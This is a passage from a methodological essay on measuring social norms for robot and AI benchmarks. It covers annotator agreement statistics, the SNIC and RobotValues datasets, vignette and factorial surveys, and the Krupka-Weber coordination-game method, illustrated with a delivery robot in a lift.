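where D_o is the observed disagreement, meaning how often two labels *for the same scene* differ, and D_e is the expected disagreement, meaning how often two labels differ if we draw them from the whole dataset without regard to scene. Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree. It is 0 if labels for the same scene are no more alike than labels for different scenes.

Three invented datasets show how this behaves:

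| Dataset | Two annotators agree | D_o | D_e | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% approve of every scene | 52% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 90% approve of every scene | 82% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 90% approve of half the scenes, 10% approve of the rest | 82% | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

In the second dataset, every scene has a strong norm, yet alpha is zero. This is because alpha measures whether the labels distinguish scenes from one another, and here people approve of everything. A low alpha therefore does not by itself show that people disagree about the norm. To tell whether they do, one also needs the raw agreement and the overall mix of labels.

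In SHREC, alpha was 0.764. Together with the raw agreement of 91.3%, this implies that annotators would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. Klaus Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.8 and accepts values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions, so by his rule of thumb SHREC's alpha supports only tentative conclusions. However, even a high alpha would not show that the annotators belong to the right reference group. Training also raises alpha because annotators learn to apply the same definitions, which the robot's users have not been taught.

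### SNIC: rules first, people second

Designers can also write the norms themselves and then check whether people act on them, instead of asking annotators what is appropriate. Social Chemistry 101, a 2020 text dataset behind this kind of work, pairs situations from online forums with rules of thumb. One situation is asking a boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex, and the rule is that it's okay to ask a partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, argue that such rules are too far from physical tasks to help a robot in a kitchen. They built SNIC (Situated Norms in Context) around seven concrete rules and two conflicts between rules. For example, one should cook with clean tools, and one should not clean an item that somebody is using.

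A SNIC scene tests a rule indirectly, through an ambiguous request. In one scene, a robot is helping to cook, and a person says "hand me the spatula". A clean spatula is on the counter with a dirty one beside it, and another dirty one is in the sink. Someone who knows the rule will take the request to mean the clean one.

Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 such scenes and showed six to each of 210 people on Prolific, so that nine or ten people judged each scene. Participants ticked the object or objects that the speaker might mean and explained why. The team kept a scene if the object their rule picked out received the most votes or tied for the most. They kept only 51 scenes; in the other 69, the rule failed to predict the most common choice.

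Even in the 51 scenes that passed, support for the rules was mixed. The published figures for all nine groups add up to 460 responses. In 50% of these, the participant chose only the object that the rule picked out, in 34% they chose it along with other objects, and in 16% they didn't choose it. Support was weakest for the rule that dirty items on a library floor come before books, where 31% chose only the intended object and 29% left it out.

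Abrams and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected statistic similar to alpha, for whether participants included the intended object. It ranges from −0.11 to 0.22, and seven of the nine values are below 0.1. Most participants included the intended object in nearly every scene, as in the second invented dataset above, and kappa will then be close to zero however strong the norm is. The low values therefore don't show that people answered at random. The percentages are better evidence here, and they show a moderate preference for the objects that the rules selected.

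The indirect question has a different problem, because participants said what the speaker meant, not what would be appropriate. In the spatula scene, the clean spatula also belongs to the speaker, so someone might choose it for that reason without considering hygiene. Some participants mentioned cleanliness in their explanations, which helps distinguish the two reasons, but the choice of object alone does not.

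The team then expanded the 51 scenes to 9,000 by using templates to swap in other objects and settings. They did not check the new scenes with people because they reasoned that the substitutions leave the norm unchanged. That seems reasonable for clean and dirty mugs, but it means a large test can depend on very few human answers. The rule against serving with decorative items accounts for 1,000 of the 9,000 scenes, but its support comes from two original scenes and 17 responses, so the sample size for that norm is closer to 17 than to 1,000.

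GPT-4.1 chose the intended object in 57% of the 9,000 scenes, and in 99.6% when it also received the list of rules and a formal description of the scene. Abrams and colleagues conclude that models can follow such norms but don't reliably infer them, which agrees with the results from NormAct. The higher score is also a reason for caution about the labels, because it shows nearly perfect agreement with the designers, whereas human participants chose only the designers' object half of the time. This comparison is rough because participants could choose several objects. The team call SNIC a diagnostic testbed, not a definitive benchmark, and say that future work needs better methods for establishing that people agree on the norms.

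### RobotValues: reactions written by models

Filming in people's homes is slow and intrusive, so generating the scenes and even the human opinions is an attractive alternative. Han, Kim and Jo (2026) generated both for 8,707 household situations in *Robot Values*. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall and crying. The robot could mop the floor so that nobody slips, or try to comfort her.

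Each situation began with a few facts about a respondent to the World Values Survey, such as country, age, household and occupation, along with a room and a time of day. A language model used these to write a scene in which a robot has to decide what to do. Models then wrote 17 possible actions, each favouring a different value. Ten of the values came from Li and colleagues' work on household robot norms. For every person the decision would affect, a model wrote a first-person reaction to each action and noted whether that person would support or oppose it. A model then used these reactions to infer which value each action favours. An image generator drew the scene from the robot's point of view.

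Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then checked the results against yes-or-no criteria. In a pilot, it had used a scale from 1 to 5 and given a 4 or 5 more than 85% of the time. One author then spent about 30 hours looking through all the remaining images. After these checks, 54.4% of the initial 16,000 scenes remained.

The benchmark's main task has no correct action. Han and colleagues ask each model to choose the most appropriate action, then analyse which values its choices tend to favour. In another task, the instructions name a value, and an action is correct if it favours that value. When the named value conflicted with the model's usual choice, the ten models' success rates ranged from 13.4% to 24.6%, compared with about 20% for random guessing.

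No householder reacted to any of these scenes. Two authors checked the automatic filters against their own judgments and found close agreement, with average scores from 0.88 to 0.98 out of 1. This shows that the filters correctly applied the authors' criteria, such as whether a reaction supports the value that the model extracted from it. But a reaction can be coherent and plausible and still be one that no real person in that position would have. For example, a survey record can show that someone is a retired farmer who lives alone, but not how she would feel about a robot reading the labels on her medicine.

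Errors that language models share are a particular worry. If language models in general underestimate how embarrassing it is to have a robot walk in on a private moment, the simulated residents will underestimate it too, and a tested model that makes the same mistake will appear correct. Han and colleagues used five models from three families to reduce the influence of any one of them, which helps with errors particular to one model but not with errors they all share.

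Han and colleagues claim less than EgoNormia or SNIC does. Their labels state which value an action favours, not whether it is acceptable, and a language model can probably judge the favoured value quite well. The results for the main task are about the models and would stand even if every simulated reaction were wrong, but they are hard to evaluate. Models tended to put safety and people's routines ahead of privacy, which Han and colleagues call concerning because earlier studies show that privacy matters to users. They may be right, but users can care about privacy and still want the robot to mop the floor first. Finding out whether the models choose privacy too rarely would require asking real people about the same scenes, and a random sample of a few hundred would be enough for a start.

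### What a benchmark loses when it drops disagreements

EgoNormia and SNIC both lost more than half of their initial items, and much of that loss came from human review. For EgoNormia, Rezaei and colleagues report that the annotators' round halved the number of usable samples and that 85% of the remainder passed their own review. Applied to the initial 4,446 samples, those rates would leave about 1,890, which is close to the final 1,853, so nearly all of the loss appears to have come from these two checks.

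Some of the rejected questions were surely flawed. GPT-4o may have misdescribed the clip, and the team found many errors in Ego4D's narrations, which can make a question ambiguous or wrong. But two annotators will also disagree about a clear question when the population is divided on the answer. Filtering for agreement removes both kinds of question, so the remaining benchmark covers mainly cases on which most people agree.

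The effect on the human score is easy to calculate. Imagine 1,000 scenes with a yes-or-no answer. In 500 of them, 95% of people hold the same view, and in the other 500 people split 60 to 40, as they did over the lift. We keep a scene only if all of its annotators agree, use their answer as the label, and then ask a new person:

| Annotators who must agree | Settled scenes kept | Divided scenes kept | Score of a new person |
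|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 500 | 500 | 71% |
| 2 | 453 | 260 | 80% |
| 5 | 387 | 44 | 91% |

The human score rises from 71% to 91% only because the filter removes the scenes on which people differ. The remaining labels are more reliable, but a reader who sees only the final benchmark would conclude that people nearly always agree about manners, when they disagreed in half of the original scenes.

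EgoNormia has a smaller "verified" set that works like the last row. It consists of 200 questions on which five annotators agreed. The published human score is 100% on every measure, but this follows from how the questions were chosen and shouldn't be read as a finding about people. The best model scored 64.7% on this set. That is stronger evidence of model error than 53.9% on the full set, because a model that fails a question on which all five annotators agree has probably made a real mistake.

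SNIC's filter differs in that it compares participants' choices with the designers' predictions as well as with one another. If all ten participants had picked the same object, but not the one the rule predicted, the scene would have been among the 69 that the team dropped, even though such agreement would be excellent evidence of a shared expectation. EgoNormia handles this case better because its annotators could reject all the options and write their own.

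The designers reply that a scored test needs answers other people would reproduce. Rezaei and colleagues say they used two validators to make human performance replicable, and they list high human consensus among the benchmark's goals. I think this is right, within limits, because it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for approving of the robot in the lift when 60% of people approve too. And if a model can't handle settled cases, there's little point in testing it on divided ones.

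But the reply justifies removing divided scenes only from the score, not from the dataset. A delivery robot will meet situations on which five strangers would disagree. The lift scene, which it meets every morning, would pass a five-person filter less than 9% of the time. In a divided scene the best behaviour may be to ask, or to take the option that bothers the fewest people, and a benchmark without such scenes can't test for either.

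Designers could avoid most of this loss at little extra cost. They could publish the rejected items with every annotator's answer, so that others can separate the badly written questions from those that divided annotators, and use existing measures to score models against the full spread of answers. They could also compute the human score from people who did not help choose the questions. Scenes that divide annotators would need far more than two annotators each, but at EgoNormia's rate of $0.40 per answer, a hundred opinions about the lift would cost $40.

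## Asking people to judge described situations

A vignette survey describes each scene in a sentence or two on a screen, so researchers can collect a hundred opinions about the lift cheaply, without filming anything. One respondent can judge dozens of scenes in a sitting.

### A grid of behaviours and situations

The standard design is about fifty years old. In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (Price and Bouffard, 1974), 52 American undergraduates judged 15 behaviours in each of 15 situations. The behaviours, such as talking, eating, belching and shouting, came from diaries that students had kept for a day. Ratings varied with the behaviour (shouting was rated less appropriate than eating overall) and with the situation, since some places allow much less than others. They also varied with the particular combination, which is why the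 study paired every behaviour with every situation. A designer who knew only the average rating for shouting and the average rating for behaviour at football games could badly misjudge shouting at a football game.

Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Their procedure is a good template:

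1. *List behaviours.* They kept 14 of the original 15, dropped sleeping because a sleeper isn't acting consciously, took five more from a 2011 study and added others from a brainstorming session. This gave 37, including flirting, taking a selfie and bringing a dog.
2. *List situations.* They reused the 15 from 1974, among them a bus, a church, a job interview, a lift and one's own room.
3. *Cross the lists.* 37 × 15 = 555 scenarios.
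4. *Give each respondent a random part.* To avoid tiring people, each respondent saw 10 of the behaviours in 5 of the situations, or 50 scenarios.
5. *Choose a scale.* Respondents indicated how appropriate each behaviour would be, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).
6. *Recruit a sample.* 555 US adults took part through Prolific in January 2023, roughly balanced by gender, age, politics and education. (It is a coincidence that there were as many people as scenarios.)
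7. *Average the ratings of each scenario.*

The team left out behaviours that people are clearly obliged to perform, so the grid covers what one may do in a lift but not duties such as letting others out first. A designer can cover a duty by asking people to rate a breach of it, such as "board before the others have got out".

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) later used the same ratings to test language models and reports about 40 ratings per scenario. However, 555 people rating 50 scenarios each would give 50 ratings per scenario. The difference seems to come from a mistake that Eriksson and colleagues disclose. Their main survey left out "fight" and listed "pray audibly" twice, so they recruited 150 more people, who rated only "fight" and four other behaviours. If these people also saw five situations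 each, the total is 405 × 50 + 150 × 25 = 24,000 ratings, or about 43 per scenario.

The median standard error of a scenario's average was 0.32, with a range from 0.04 to 0.53. A standard error is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number, so we can work backwards:

0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.0

In a typical scenario, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points on the ten-point scale, and the average has a 95% margin of about 0.6 points either way. That is precise enough to place reading in class, which averaged 7.89, above the scale's midpoint of 4.5. Kissing at the movies averaged 4.57, and with a typical margin its true value could be from 3.9 to 5.2, on either side of the midpoint. A benchmark that converts ratings into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" should leave scenarios whose margin includes the midpoint out of the score or collect more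 ratings for them.

Eriksson and colleagues also compared men with women, people above and below 40, graduates with non-graduates, and liberals with conservatives. The correlations between the groups' ratings ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. This is some reassurance that a slightly unbalanced sample won't distort the results, but the correlations are based on ratings of the 37 behaviours averaged over all the situations. Two groups' averages could correlate almost perfectly even if the groups disagreed about praying aloud on a bus. The correlations also wouldn't reveal whether one group rated everything a point lower.

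The ratings change over time. For the 14 behaviours in both surveys, people were generally somewhat less approving in 2023 than in 1974, and approval fell most for fighting and arguing. The change from students to a broader sample may explain some of this, but that is less likely because age and education groups agreed closely in 2023.

It is less clear which kind of belief the survey measured, because people could answer "How appropriate would it be?" with a personal view or a normative expectation. Strimling and colleagues argue that each rating is mainly a person's estimate of a shared standard rather than a statement of taste. This is plausible for belching at a job interview, but a rider asked about the old man standing on the bus could honestly report either belief. The lift specification therefore collects the two beliefs separately.

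### Varying the details at random

The description "talk on the phone in an elevator" leaves out how full the elevator is, how long the call lasts and whether it is urgent. A factorial survey includes such details and varies them at random. *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments* (2020) explains that this variation lets researchers estimate how much each detail influences the judgment. Because each person's version is chosen at random, people who read about a full elevator should be no different on average from those who read about a half-empty one, so researchers can attribute a difference in their ratings to the crowding.

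*Morality on the road* applies the design to ordinary driving. In one scenario, a parent rushing to get a child to school comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, either stops or speeds up, and the outcome is either good or bad, which makes eight versions.

For the lift, a designer might write: "A [delivery robot / human courier] is bringing [an ordinary parcel / urgently needed medicine] to a resident. The lift is [half empty / full except for one space]. The [robot / courier] boards last and stands close to the other passengers." This also makes eight versions. Suppose 800 riders each judge one of them, 100 per version, and the following percentages find the behaviour appropriate (the figures are invented):

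| | Half empty, parcel | Half empty, medicine | Nearly full, parcel | Nearly full, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 42% | 46% | 60% | 72% |
| Courier | 50% | 54% | 80% | 84% |

To find the effect of crowding, we compare the average for the four versions with a nearly full lift (74%) with the average for the four with a half-empty one (48%). Standing close is 26 percentage points more acceptable when there is nowhere else to stand. By the same method, urgency adds 6 points and being a robot subtracts 12. The design is efficient because each comparison uses all 800 answers.

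The effects can also depend on one another. A nearly full lift raises approval of the courier by 30 points but of the robot by only 22, perhaps because people think a robot could just as well wait. With 800 answers, the margin of error is about 6 points for a single effect and 13 for a difference between two effects. The 26-point and 12-point effects clearly exceed the margin of error, the 6-point effect of urgency is borderline, and the 8-point difference between robot and courier could easily be chance. To measure that difference as precisely as the single effects, the designer would need four times as many answers.

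Each rider could judge all four versions for one actor, cutting the number of riders from 800 to 200. But one person's answers tend to be similar, so the analysis would have to account for this. The comparison between robot and courier would lose the most precision, because only 100 people would judge each.

### How many people to ask

For a single scene with a yes-or-no judgment, the number of raters needed for a margin of error E is

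n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the share of the population that approves and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Nobody knows p in advance, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of ten percentage points either way:

n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96

A margin of error of five percentage points requires 384 raters, and a margin of three points requires 1,067. The typical cell of the 555-scenario survey had 40 raters, which would give a margin of about 15 points on a yes-or-no question.

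If 60% of 96 riders approve of the robot in the lift, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. A sample of 96 is barely enough to show that a majority approves, and too few to tell a narrow majority from a comfortable one. A small reference group requires a smaller sample. If only 300 people ride the lift regularly, surveying 73 of them gives the same ten-point margin, because they are a large share of the people whose opinion counts.

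The designer also has to choose between covering more scenes and measuring each one more precisely. About 22,000 judgments are enough for 555 scenes with 40 raters each, or for 231 scenes with 96 raters each. It probably makes sense to start with fewer raters on many scenes and then add raters for the scenes where the result is close.

These formulas account only for chance variation between random samples, not for the error from asking the wrong people. An online panel isn't a random sample of the people who use one building's lift.

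### Short phrases and missing physical detail

"Run in one's own room" averaged 5.15 in the American survey, close to the middle of the scale. Some respondents may have pictured running on a treadmill, and others running heavily across the floor above a neighbour's bedroom. If half pictured the treadmill and answered 8, and the other half pictured the neighbour and answered 2, the average would be 5, which doesn't match anyone's judgment of either situation.

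"Read in church" received an average rating of 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that people thought of hymns, prayers or scripture. Someone who pictured a thriller would probably have given a lower rating. When the team gave the scenarios to language models, they specified that writing on a bus means writing while riding it, not writing on its surface.

This kind of ambiguity widens the spread of ratings, but so does real disagreement about the norm. The scenario with the largest standard error, 0.53, would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 if 40 people rated it, close to what we would see if half of them chose 1 and the other half chose 8. To find out which is the cause, the designer can ask some respondents what they pictured, or write two versions of the scenario, each replacing the ambiguous phrase with an explicit one. If people largely agree about each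 version, the original wording caused the spread.

Longer descriptions help, but some details are hard to put into words. *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)* points out that readers must fill the gaps in a text from imagination, while a video shows the concrete features. "Stands close to the other passengers" could mean twenty centimetres or eighty. The phrase also leaves out the robot's speed, its noise and whether it brushed against somebody's coat, which may be what a passenger would object to.

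### The same scene as text and as video

Several studies have tested whether this matters by giving people the same scene in different formats. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* used security-camera footage of four real assaults and robberies, one of them in a lift. Each of 561 online participants either watched the video of one incident or read an accurate description of it, and then rated the victim's character. On an absolute scale, the two groups gave almost the same ratings (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations). When participants compared the victim with themselves, those who had seen the video were harsher by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect of format depended on the question, so a designer can't assume that a test with one question holds for others. These incidents were also violent crimes, so the results may not apply to manners.

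*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) examines situations closer to everyday conduct. Its scenes showed ordinary traffic and varied whether the driver had good or bad character, whether a rule was broken, and whether there was a collision. In one of the paper's two studies, 226 professional ethicists judged video clips and 231 judged written versions. Across both studies, the driver's character strongly and consistently affected people's judgments, while the effects of rule-breaking and collisions were less robust. The format changed the size of these effects in mixed ways, and Cecchini and colleagues conclude that different formats may suit different kinds of moral information.

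*Fear of the Dark?* (Eifler and Petzold, 2022) compared written vignettes with photographs in a survey on fear of crime. The formats differed only for physical features of the setting, such as darkness, where photographs did slightly better. However, the written versions seemed to produce slightly less measurement error. Text formats seem to differ less from one another. *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments* found no difference between running text and a table when 408 students rated 20 vignettes each.

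Xu, Ng and colleagues (2012) compared people's responses to a robot presented in text, on video and live. The format influenced several aspects of people's acceptance of the robot, and more realistic formats led people to point out more design problems. This is a practical reason not to rely on text alone, since a problem that no respondent thinks of can't affect the ratings.

Video seems to be a fair substitute for live interaction, though the live samples are small. In *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, a pilot study by Woods, Walters and colleagues, people judged a robot that approached from different directions to bring them an object, and their live and video judgments showed moderate to high agreement. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) showed 385 people online videos of a robot that needed help to get through an exterior door, with four variants of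 its behaviour, and then tested two of the variants on 26 people at a real door. The live results agreed with the online ones. But a comparison between two groups of about 13 people can reliably detect only a very large difference, so the live test is weak evidence about subtle ones.

For the lift, a study could reasonably use text for facts that a camera can't show, such as whose parcel it is and how urgent it is, and video for distance and movement. Filming all eight versions of the factorial survey would be expensive. Researchers could film two and compare the ratings with those for the same two versions in text, to see whether the other six need filming too.

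### Polite answers and tired respondents

People may also give the answer that makes them look good. Forster and Neugebauer (2024) report a possible example in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers in Germany who had advertised apprenticeships. Employers invited applicants with Turkish names 7 percentage points less often than those with German names. Eight weeks later, the researchers asked the same employers to judge very similar profiles in a survey, without mentioning the earlier applications. The name made no significant difference in the 3,840 judgments from the 480 employers who completed the survey.

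Two of the study's results suggest that politeness, though it seems the obvious explanation, may not fully explain why the gap was missing from the survey. The gap was also missing among employers who scored low on a scale of socially desirable answering. The survey also failed to match real outcomes for a less sensitive characteristic, having dropped out of higher education. Applicants who had dropped out did 2.8 points better in reality, a statistically insignificant difference, but 5 points worse in the survey.

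Polite answers may distort a norm benchmark less than they distort a study of hiring. An employer who hides a preference probably knows that others would disapprove of it, and that knowledge is a normative expectation. If the benchmark's ground truth is what people believe others find appropriate, a polite answer can still be correct. Polite answers distort data on personal views more, because they shift the reported views towards what people think they are supposed to say, which can hide pluralistic ignorance.

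Tired or bored respondents are easier to spot, since many of them keep giving the same answer. Cecchini and colleagues excluded 96 of the 796 ethicists they recruited because their answers hardly varied. Such respondents make effects look smaller than they are. If a quarter of riders tick "somewhat appropriate" whatever the vignette describes, a true crowding effect of 26 points will appear as about 20. Designers can limit the number of vignettes, randomise their order and include a few scenes with an obvious answer, such as a fight at a job interview. But they should be careful about excluding people for identical answers, because someone who approves of everything the robot does will also give them. Excluding people who answer quickly may not help either. In Forster and Neugebauer's survey, the results were no closer to reality among employers who took longer over each profile.

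### Checking vignettes against real votes

A more encouraging test comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and then voted in secret. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, gave survey respondents the same kind of information and compared their answers with the referendum results. The comparison is unusually clean because the researchers knew what the voters had read about each applicant.

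They recruited 1,979 Swiss citizens at random from the municipalities that had held such votes. In 2014, more than ten years after the last referendums, respondents considered hypothetical applicants who varied in seven characteristics, such as country of origin, education and language skills. Respondents saw applicants either one at a time or in pairs, and either in a paragraph of text or in a table, a format known as a conjoint. In a fifth version they had to choose one applicant from each pair. The team then compared 21 effects of these characteristics with the effects in the real votes:

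| Survey design | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Pairs, text | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One at a time, table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One at a time, text | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Pairs, table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | – |
| The same, with university students and staff | 7 | 28 | – |

In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The paired table reproduced this penalty almost exactly. The single text vignette did not show it, although it looked most like the leaflets and is probably the format social scientists use most. Hainmueller and colleagues think that pairs made people pay more attention. People who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the task without complaining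 more about its length, and fewer of them accepted every applicant. A lift survey could also show two versions of the robot's behaviour side by side and ask for a separate rating of each.

The university sample did worst. Its answers did not show the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants at all, even though the same format had worked fairly well with the general population. The choice of respondents therefore mattered more than the layout of the questions, which is a good reason to recruit riders from the actual building even if a national panel is easier to reach.

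Even the best design got the overall level wrong, predicting that 21% of the actual applicants would fail when 37% did. This matters for benchmarks because a rule such as "acceptable if most people approve" depends on the level. An error of 16 points in either direction would put the robot's 60% anywhere from 44% to 76%. Forster and Neugebauer found roughly the reverse: the survey came close to the overall invitation rate (59%, compared with 54% in reality) but got the effects wrong. The two studies therefore can't both be a general guide to which part of a vignette survey to trust.

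Both studies compared what people say they would decide with what they actually decide, and neither tested everyday norms. A norm survey instead asks what is appropriate, and people can sincerely judge an act wrong and still do it or put up with it. Forster and Neugebauer recommend that researchers keep using vignettes for normative judgments, which is what the method was developed for. That recommendation is reasonable, but their results don't show that such judgments are accurate.

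In an equivalent test for the lift, the designer would run the robot for a few weeks, ask passengers as they get out how appropriate its behaviour was, and ask other riders in the same building to judge the written description. With about 192 people in each group, the designer could estimate the difference between the two approval rates to within ten percentage points.

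## Paying people to predict what others find appropriate

Responses to a vignette survey can mix personal views with normative expectations, so economists often pay respondents to predict one another's answers. This gives respondents a reason to set aside their own opinions and report what they think others find appropriate.

### The Krupka-Weber method

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), introduced the version that most economists now use:

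1. *Describe the situation.* Respondents read a vignette about somebody who has to make a choice, with a list of everything that person could do.
2. *Rate every act.* There are four ratings: very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate and very socially appropriate. There is no neutral option.
3. *Pay for matching.* At the end, the researchers draw one act at random. A respondent earns a bonus if their rating of that act is the modal rating, meaning the one that most participants in the session gave.
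4. *Convert the ratings to numbers.* The four ratings count as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1.
5. *Average them.* The mean rating of an act a is N(a). If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of respondents who gave each rating, from lowest to highest, then N(a) = −p₁ − p₂/3 + p₃/3 + p₄.

The values of N(a) for all the available acts form the norm function. It shows which act people consider best and how bad they consider each of the others.

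Step 3 turns the survey into a coordination game, in which everybody wins by giving the same answer and no answer is inherently better than another. If respondents all expected one another to tick the first box, they would earn the bonus by ticking it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who can't communicate solve such games by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. Krupka and Weber assume that when the question is about social appropriateness, the shared norm is the focal point. They left out a neutral rating because unsure respondents might all choose it, whatever the norm was. They used four ratings because fewer would hide differences of degree, while more would make matching so hard that people might look for cues other than the norm.

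Some later studies reviewed by Charness and colleagues used six ratings or a continuous scale, and some paid respondents for matching one randomly chosen participant, which is easier to explain than matching the most common rating. Researchers also have to specify whom respondents should match. In two of the studies reviewed, people with different social identities (Republicans and Democrats, for example) didn't apply their own group's standards unless the experiment drew attention to that identity. For the lift, researchers should therefore tell respondents to match other people who ride this building's lifts at least once a week.

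### The 2013 dictator games

Krupka and Weber tested the method on two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version A starts with $10 and may give some of it to B. In the "bully" version both start with $5, and A may give B money or take it. The same eleven final divisions are possible in both. The 199 raters, recruited at three US universities, each rated one version before going on to others, and earned $5 or $10 for a match. Some of the mean ratings were:

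| Final division (A, B) | Standard | Bully |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $0, $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Raters found it slightly appropriate for A to end up with $6 by giving $4, but slightly inappropriate for A to end up with the same amount by taking $1. This means raters were judging the act as well as its result.

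To find out whether people act on these ratings, Krupka and Weber assumed that the value, or utility, of an act to the person choosing is

U(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

where π(a) is the money that the person gets, V is how much they value it, and γ (gamma) is how much they care about the norm. Someone with γ = 0 simply takes the most money. A separate group of 106 students then played as A for real money, 52 in the standard version and 54 in the bully version, without having seen the rating task.

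To estimate γ from their choices, Krupka and Weber set V(π) = βπ, so that every dollar is worth the same amount β, and used a conditional logit model. In this model the probability of choosing an act is

P(a) = exp(U(a)) / Σ exp(U(b))

where the sum runs over all the available acts b. The estimates are the values of β and γ that make the students' actual choices most probable, in this case β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. Moving from −1 to 1 on the rating scale adds 2γ to the utility of an act and each dollar adds β, so an act's being very appropriate rather than very inappropriate was worth 2γ/β = $5.66 to these students.

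We can use the estimates to compare keeping everything with splitting equally:

| | Utility of keeping $10 | Utility of splitting equally |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.56 − 1.858 × 0.80 = 5.07 | 3.28 + 1.858 × 0.87 = 4.90 |
| Bully | 6.56 − 1.858 × 0.90 = 4.89 | 3.28 + 1.858 × 0.93 = 5.01 |

Keeping everything is slightly more attractive than splitting equally in the standard version, and slightly less attractive in the bully version. The model predicts 0.84 equal splits for every person who keeps everything in the standard version, and 1.13 in the bully version. In the actual standard game, 8 people split equally and 16 kept everything, a ratio of 0.50. In the bully version, 18 split equally and 16 kept everything, a ratio of 1.13. The model correctly predicts that the ratio is higher in the bully version, but it overestimates the ratio in the standard version.

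The choices also show that the method measures something other than what people usually do (the descriptive norm). In the standard version, 83% of raters called the equal split very appropriate, but only 8 of the 52 students chose it.

Krupka and Weber also collected ratings for games that other economists had already run. In one, A could decline to play, collect $10 and leave B unaware that there had been anything to share. Most of the people who had played that game chose this option, and raters gave it −0.07, compared with −0.80 for openly keeping $10. In another game, A had $5 to share. Giving nothing was rated −0.75, but only −0.26 when A could also have taken a dollar from B. The list of acts in a benchmark can therefore change the rating of each one. If the lift survey included "push past the passengers", standing close to them might look acceptable.

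A benchmark needs N(a) but not γ, which describes how people choose. The behavioural results are useful mainly as evidence that N(a) measures something people care about.

### The hundred riders, paid to match

Suppose the hundred people who gave their personal views of the robot in the lift now rate its behaviour again, and this time each earns a bonus for matching the most common rating. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones:

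| Rating | Personal view | Paid to match |
|---|---|---|
| Very inappropriate (−1) | 10 | 15 |
| Somewhat inappropriate (−1/3) | 30 | 55 |
| Somewhat appropriate (1/3) | 45 | 25 |
| Very appropriate (1) | 15 | 5 |
| Mean | +0.10 | −0.20 |

The second mean is −0.15 − 0.55/3 + 0.25/3 + 0.05 = −0.20. With a hundred answers of each kind, the gap of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 0.15, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap also doesn't depend on the ratings being evenly spaced. If "somewhat" counted as a half instead of a third, the means would be +0.125 and −0.25.

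Sixty riders find the robot's behaviour appropriate, but 70 predict that the most common answer will be "inappropriate". This mismatch is called pluralistic ignorance, and it could easily arise in a lift, where people rarely talk. A rider who doesn't mind the robot sees others standing stiffly beside it and concludes that they do mind, and they conclude the same about her.

The payment doesn't correct this mistake. A doorman who has talked with everyone in the building and knows that most of them are fine with the robot would still do best to answer "somewhat inappropriate", because the others will answer that. He would earn the bonus along with the 54 other people who chose it. The method rewards people for knowing what the group believes its standard is, even when that belief is mistaken.

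A benchmark should use the −0.20 figure if it tests whether a robot follows the building's social norm. A model that squeezes in should then lose the point, because most passengers will see the robot doing something they believe the others object to. The +0.10 figure, which comes from people's personal views, is the right one for finding out how much the robot really bothers them, for instance when the building's management wants to know whether to buy one. Personal views are also the better guide to what riders would say in a private feedback form.

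One can reasonably object to using −0.20 at all. Robots trained to satisfy it would wait for the next lift, which would delay deliveries for a politeness that most riders don't personally want. On Brennan and colleagues' rival account, a norm exists only if members personally support the principle, so there may be no norm against squeezing in here. But a robot that acts on the private majority view would look rude to nearly everyone, at least until the riders learned what their neighbours think. It seems best to score norm-following against the normative expectations, publish the personal views beside them, and flag every scene where the two means have opposite signs. Management could also post the results in the lobby and repeat the survey a few months later.

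### Bicchieri and Xiao's two steps

A designer who wants both figures can use a method that Bicchieri and Xiao introduced in 2009. As Charness and colleagues describe it, participants read about a dictator game and said yes or no to whether the dictator should split the money about equally. They were not paid for this answer. They then guessed how many other participants had said yes, and earned money if the guess was right.

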